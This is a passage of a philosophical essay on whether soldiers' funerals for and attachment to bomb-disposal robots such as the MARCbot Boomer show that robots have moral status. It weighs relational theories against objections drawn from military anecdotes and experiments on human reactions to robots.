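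### Human judges and conflicting relationships

Barrow adds that the relational approach is as human-centred as the theories Gunkel wants to replace. Gunkel complains that humans have made themselves "judge and jury" of who counts morally, but in his own theory humans still judge, one case at a time. Coeckelbergh had made a similar point in a review of an earlier book by Gunkel, and in his own work he accepts that it is humans who ascribe moral status.

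This objection isn't very damaging in general. Humans have to apply any moral theory they use, and they can do so without favouring themselves. Barrow also allows that a relationist could accept the charge. But the objection is more awkward in the case of a robot like Boomer, whose moral status would depend entirely on whether its team liked it. A Marine told González about a robot that its team disliked and destroyed. If treatment creates moral status, that robot had no claim on its team, even if it had done the same job as Boomer.

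Barrow also objects that the approach doesn't guide people's actions. If something has moral status, everyone should have a reason to protect it, but a relationship seems to give reasons only to the people in it. Barrow's example is Jibo, a robot sold as something between an appliance and a family member. A family might be fond of its Jibo, but it is unclear how a relationist could justify condemning a stranger who mistreated it.

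The same problem arose in practice at the military repair shops. Sandry describes soldiers who brought in damaged robots and wanted those same robots back, while the technicians were pragmatic about replacing any that were beyond repair. Suppose a technician scrapped a robot that its team regarded as a comrade. The relational approach can explain why the team would be upset, but it doesn't establish whether the technician wronged the robot. Coeckelbergh would want the people involved to work out how to respond in the particular case. That advice is sensible, but by giving it he would largely concede Barrow's point. The technician's duty to the soldiers is much easier to identify. He should have made an honest attempt at the repair and, if it failed, told them tactfully.

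## Objections to using the funerals as evidence

Even someone who accepts the relational approach might doubt that the robots' funerals support it. People hold funerals for many reasons, and soldiers also treated robots in ways that suggest they owed the machines nothing.

### Mourning and the mourners

Atherton writes in *Funeral Rituals For Robot Dogs* that funerals are about the relationship between the mourners and whatever they mourn. On this view, the ceremony at Taji, if it happened, is evidence about the soldiers involved but very little evidence about the MARCbot.

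People have long treated other equipment in similar ways, yet hardly anyone thinks that a ship has moral status because its crew named it. González mentions Melanesian islanders who give their canoes humorous nicknames, bus drivers in India and Guatemala who "dress" their vehicles in bright colours, and European troops who talked about tanks and ships as if they were people. According to Schroeder, many Reddit users in 2013 compared naming a robot to naming a gun, a truck or a ship.

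A relationist can reply that holding a funeral for a machine goes well beyond naming it. The Outline points out that an office water cooler is useful too, but a funeral for one would seem bizarre. It concludes that the soldiers had formed a social relationship with Boomer during its long service. This is a good answer to the comparison with trucks, but it only explains why soldiers would mourn a robot, not whether the robot has moral status.

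The relationist might add that human funerals are also about the mourners' relationship with the dead, and nobody concludes from this that the dead person didn't matter. But we have other reasons to think that a person mattered, which would still hold if nobody came to the funeral. The only reason offered for thinking that the robot Boomer mattered is how the soldiers treated it.

The ceremony may also have been partly a joke, and such jokes are easily lost in retelling. The sign that accused Ben's friend of killing his robot may be an example. In University of Washington Magazine, the operator puts up the sign himself and it reads "why me?" If this is the same sign, the retelling turned a joke at the operator's expense into something closer to a lament. Coeckelbergh thinks that moral status grows through social practices, so a relationist could reply that a custom may begin as a joke and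 become serious. But there is little evidence that robot burials ever became an established custom.

Fear may also explain the funerals, because soldiers could see from a wrecked robot what the bomb could have done to them. But fear can't explain all mourning for machines. The NASA crew of the Mars rover Opportunity faced no such danger, but when the rover stopped working after 14 years, they sent it Billie Holiday's "I'll Be Seeing You" as a last transmission.

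People need little prompting to talk about a machine's death. In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) asked 40 students to sort screws for about two minutes while an industrial robotic arm seemed to follow what they were doing. Each student then switched the arm off. For half the students, all the motors cut out at once, while for the rest the arm first folded slowly inwards. Seventeen of the 20 students who saw the abrupt shutdown described it in negative terms such as "dying" or "lifeless", compared with three of the 20 who saw the gradual one. Most of the others who saw the gradual shutdown used neutral terms such as "going to sleep".

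But the students who saw the abrupt shutdown rated the arm less lifelike than the other group did, with an average of 2.68 compared with 3.09 on a five-point scale. Their talk of dying evidently didn't reflect a stronger belief that the arm was alive. Operators had worked with their robots for months and lost them to real bombs, so their feelings probably went deeper than the students'. They had also driven the robots themselves, whereas the students saw an arm that seemed to move on its own. Still, the experiment is a reason not to infer much from soldiers saying that a robot had "died".

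### Sent in a person's place

The operators Carpenter interviewed called robots tools and sent them to bombs so that no person had to go. This is awkward for the theory that a robot gets its moral status from the people who work with it, because these people didn't think they owed the robots protection.

Coeckelbergh would consider what the operators did as well as what they said. Some washed their robots, named them and felt their loss. But operators also routinely sent robots to bombs, which is part of how they treated them, whereas the reports of funerals are few and vague.

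A better reply is that armies send people into danger too. A commander can order a soldier across a minefield without denying the soldier's moral status, but owes the soldier a good reason and should look for a safer way to do the job. For bomb-disposal teams, sending the robot was the safer way. None of the operators Carpenter quotes would have sent a person to spare a robot, so they can hardly have given it the standing of a comrade. They may have given it a much lower standing, such as a claim not to be wrecked for fun.

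The relationist can also question the operators' testimony, because people who use something for deadly work have a motive to think it doesn't matter. In earlier research, people rated kangaroos as less capable of suffering when researchers labelled them as food animals. *Anti-Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether something similar happens with robots.

In the last of the six studies, 519 people imagined a robot that was physically and mentally indistinguishable from a human. One group read that such robots worked in radioactive mines, where radiation damaged them until they died. A second group read that the robots eventually wore out and died, and a third read nothing about death. All three groups then rated their agreement with statements about the robot, such as that it would be immoral to hurt it deliberately and unnecessarily.

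Moral concern averaged 35 out of 100 for the robots in the mines, compared with 49 for those that wore out and 51 for those in the third group. Participants also rated the mining robots as less able to understand that they were being harmed (40, compared with 49 and 47). This difference statistically accounted for about a quarter to a third of the drop in moral concern. The group that read about robots wearing out scored much like the third group, so the mention of death alone doesn't explain the result.

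The study somewhat supports the suspicion that operators call robots tools partly because doing so makes it easier to send them into danger. It also counts against the idea that people naturally come to feel moral concern for a machine that does dangerous work. But the participants had never worked with the robots they imagined, and no robot had saved their lives. Some may also have thought that sparing human miners justified the harm, which would lower their scores without any self-deception. Most importantly, the robots in the story were mentally indistinguishable from people, so denying that they understood harm looked like an excuse, whereas an operator who says that a MARCbot can't understand harm is right.

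### The robot driven over a pressure plate

A Marine who had served in Iraq told González about an "obnoxious" robot that accelerated for no reason, steered unpredictably and often drove into a ditch beside a suspected bomb. When the team next found a bomb in the field, they drove the robot "straight over the pressure plate" and blew it to pieces.

A Reddit comment by the user The_Real_Opie closely matches this description and may well come from the same Marine, so the two accounts count as one witness. In the part Schroeder quotes, the user adds that the Marines had no money for a new robot and couldn't get this one repaired in reasonable time. The quotation ends before anything is destroyed, so the pressure plate appears only in González's version.

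The story is a problem for anyone who uses the burial at Taji as evidence. If honouring one robot showed that it had moral status, destroying another out of irritation should show that it had none. González doesn't say what model the second robot was, but suppose it was another MARCbot, identical to the first except for a fault in its controls. Could the two differ in moral status because one team liked its robot and the other didn't?

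Relationships do change how we should treat things, but that doesn't show that affection gives something moral status. A widow's wedding ring deserves more care than an identical ring in a shop because treating it carelessly wrongs the widow. Parents owe their own children things that they don't owe other people's, even though other people's children matter just as much.

If one family loves its dog and another hates the one it has, neither family may torture its dog. The hated dog needs the protection more, since nobody will look after it out of affection. Moral status is useful largely because it protects those whom nobody likes, and it couldn't do that if it depended on being liked.

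The relationist's best reply is that the second team responded badly. Coeckelbergh allows for bad responses, and the Marine's language suggests the team saw the robot as more than a broken machine. He called it "him" and a "stupid bastard", much as mastersterling called robots like the buried one "little bastards" with a personality. Perhaps both robots had become social beings of a sort, which one team honoured and the other abused.

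But then the relationist must say what made the second response bad. It can't be the team's affection, because there was none. It might be the robot's service, but the first robot had done nothing to deserve praise and the second was not to blame for its fault. It can't be the robot's suffering either. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the philosopher Moosavi's argument that machine learning doesn't bring AI any closer to having "a good of one's own", meaning that things could go well or badly for it. Whether or not this is right about AI, a remote-controlled vehicle clearly has no good of its own.

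Coeckelbergh could avoid the problem by excluding both robots. In a 2010 paper quoted in *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022), he argued for giving "some degree of moral consideration to some intelligent social robots". A MARCbot was neither intelligent nor built to be social. But he would then be giving up the funerals as evidence and making moral consideration depend partly on what a robot is like, or at least appears to be like.

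The two teams' behaviour makes sense without any appeal to moral status, because each team could have cared mainly about its own safety. A good robot kept people away from bombs, while one stuck in a ditch beside a bomb might force somebody to fetch it. The Marine's story also shows that giving a robot a personality is different from caring about it, since his team gave the robot a personality and blew it up.

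### Unmarked civilian deaths

The Outline contrasts Boomer's funeral with the lack of funerals for Iraqi civilians, whose deaths the military called "collateral damage". It suggests that people can give human qualities to an object in front of them while ignoring humans out of sight. González asks whether soldiers will dehumanise other people while humanising "the robots sent to kill them". He cites the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who observes that soldiers' bodies become entangled with machines to keep the soldiers away from other people's bodies.

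American soldiers mourned a MARCbot but not Iraqi civilians. This is a moral criticism of the soldiers or of the war, but it also raises doubts about the evidence. If the soldiers' mourning were a guide to moral status, the robot would have mattered more than the civilians they didn't mourn. That is absurd, so their mourning is not a reliable guide.

The comparison is a little unfair to the soldiers. People don't usually hold funerals for strangers, and Iraqi families buried their own dead. Nobody seems to have asked the mourners at Taji what they felt about civilian deaths. González's remark about robots sent to kill also doesn't fit Boomer well, since Boomer was used to find bombs that could have killed civilians as well as soldiers.

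A relationist can reply that mourning is always partial, and that a soldier who buries a friend doesn't imply that strangers are worthless. The civilians also had families and neighbours, so a relational theory needn't make their moral status depend on Americans. But this reply doesn't cover a civilian who had no family and whom nobody mourned, and killing that person would have been just as wrong. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh would surely agree, since they criticise the history of excluding people from moral concern, but they would need a reason that doesn't depend on someone having held a funeral.

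Some evidence suggests that sympathy for robots can lead people to put robots ahead of humans. The Outline describes a study in which participants were more willing to sacrifice anonymous humans to save a robot the more human it looked and acted. It cautions that the participants were undergraduates responding to an abstract thought experiment. The participants also readily sacrificed robots that looked and acted like robots, as a MARCbot does.

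### Duties without moral status

One can accept all these objections and still think that other soldiers had an indirect duty to the mourners to respect the robot's remains. This duty would be just as strong if the mourners were burying a flag. It would end if the mourners stopped caring, and nobody would have owed it to the Marines who blew up their own robot.

In *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (2012), Kate Darling, a robot ethicist at the MIT Media Lab, explores whether people's habit of projecting emotions onto robots could justify limited legal protections, similar to laws against animal abuse. She thinks we protect animals partly because we bond with them, although the reason we give is that they feel pain. Robohub's *Giving rights to robots with Kate Darling* (2013) quotes her premise that, whatever animals are capable of, we want to protect them because of "our personal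 attachments to them". If so, attachment could be a reason to protect some robots too.

Darling tested people's reactions at a workshop where she asked them to torture and kill Pleos, toy robot dinosaurs. Smithsonian Magazine's *Should Robots Have Rights?* describes how one reluctant man finally struck a toy with a hatchet and the room fell silent. The silence shows that people can react strongly to a robot even when they have come to destroy it, but it doesn't show that the toy had a moral claim on them.

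Darling's premise is the weak point. Attachment may explain why the law in many countries protects dogs better than pigs, but it doesn't justify the difference. Many people would say that pigs deserve better because they can suffer. Atherton repeats a comparison from Darling's 2021 book *The New Breed* to First World War soldiers who grew so attached to their horses that they risked injury to rescue them from a burning building. The soldiers' feelings may have been much like those of an operator who wanted his robot back, but the horses could burn to death in pain, which was a reason to rescue them whether or not anyone was attached to them.

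Her proposal also fits bomb disposal awkwardly, since it concerns robots that interact with people socially. Selinger notes in *How we treat animals will inform our future with robots* that people can become attached to robots with only basic lifelike features, so a MARCbot might qualify. But a law modelled on animal abuse laws would have to let soldiers send robots to bombs. It might forbid the Marines from destroying their robot out of spite, but the ordinary rules against damaging military property would presumably cover that already.

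Another reason to treat robots decently is that mistreating them may damage a person's character. Immanuel Kant argued that a man who shoots his faithful old dog because it can no longer work does the dog no wrong, but damages his own humanity. Few people now accept that the dog isn't wronged, but the argument is more plausible for robots. Zuckerman (2013), in *Kate Darling on robot ethics*, reports that a woman told Darling she would have no problem torturing a robot and asked whether that made her a bad person. Darling said yes. A listener suggested that Darling's argument was one of virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express.

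Many ordinary people reason this way. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) showed each of 201 people one of three roughly 35-second videos of robot abuse. In one, a person broke the legs off a spider-like robot one by one. In the others, people kicked and pushed a two-legged robot, or hit, shoved and taunted a more advanced model. Average anger was 3.04 for the spider but 4.19 and 4.12 for the other two. Guilt was also lowest for the spider, although the difference was statistically significant only in comparison with the two-legged robot.

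Viewers of the spider video mostly discussed property and whether the robot could feel. One called it "excellent training" in how a robot can keep working despite damage, which is close to how the physicist in Arizona saw his mine-clearing machine. Viewers of the other videos talked more about cruelty, and one thought that anyone who wanted to mistreat a robot would probably want to mistreat people too. Others were unmoved, and one compared the robot to a toaster.

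The researchers conclude that people become more protective as robots become more humanlike. Their evidence is shaky, because each robot was abused in a different way and the paper describes the third robot as humanoid in one place and four-legged in another. The study also didn't test the viewers' belief that cruelty to robots leads to cruelty to people.

The results have limited relevance to operators in war. A MARCbot looks more like the spider than like a person, and operators lost robots to save lives, so their behaviour isn't evidence of bad character. The argument applies better to the team that used the pressure plate, though there is no sign in the story that those Marines became crueller to people.

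### Whether soldiers should get attached

Joanna Bryson thinks people should avoid such attachments where they can. In her essay *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), she argues that because people own robots and decide their goals, directly or indirectly, they should build robots as servants to which nobody owes anything. She thinks treating a robot as a person leads people to waste time and resources on it and to blame it for decisions that humans made. She also thinks it devalues real people, which is close to González's worry.

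The point about responsibility fits the war stories well, because a teller who praises Boomer's bravery leaves out the soldier who was driving. But Bryson's advice about design would not have prevented the attachment, since the Army's robots were already plain machines and some soldiers became fond of them anyway. Darling writes that people's tendency to treat robots like living things is "not going away". Bryson could answer that the operators still used their robots as tools, and that this matters most on her view.

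Carpenter had a more practical worry, that attachment to a robot might make operators hesitate. Cappuccio, Galliott and Sandoval (2021) reply in *Mapping Meaning and Purpose in Human-Robot Teams* that such attachment isn't necessarily irrational. They distinguish an automatic response to something that moves as if it were alive from a considered judgement about what it is. A soldier can respond to a robot as a teammate while knowing that it is a machine.

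Cappuccio and colleagues think the automatic response can be useful. Soldiers in a firefight have little time for analysis and coordinate by reading each other's movements. If an autonomous vehicle moved in ways that people could read as intentions, they could work with it faster and with less effort. Cappuccio and colleagues compare this to telling from a car's movements what its driver means to do. They accept that attachment could cause risky behaviour, but they call the evidence for this "scarce, merely anecdotal" and think monitoring and training could deal with it.

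The objection holds for the battlefield evidence, which consists largely of Singer's story about the soldier under machine-gun fire. But there is also some experimental evidence. A University of South Australia press release (2019) describes an experiment in which people who worked with a personified robot took on more work and "were willing to take more personal risks" to avoid endangering it. Their teams did about as well overall as those that used their robots more freely, but only because they worked harder. That willingness to take risks conflicts with what operators told Carpenter about their own decisions, although people may take risks in an experiment that they would never take near a real bomb.

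Cappuccio and colleagues also admit that there is little data on whether humanlike cues improve coordination with unmanned vehicles, and they rely partly on designers' common sense. The benefits they describe would come mainly from machines that act on their own. A bomb-disposal operator doesn't need to guess the intentions of a robot he is driving, though his teammates might infer his intentions from the way it moves.

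Neither side's argument in this dispute depends on robots having moral status. Cappuccio and colleagues say that the robots are obviously not sentient, and they defend attachment because it might help a team do its job. If attachment slowed teams down, their argument would give the Army a reason to discourage it.
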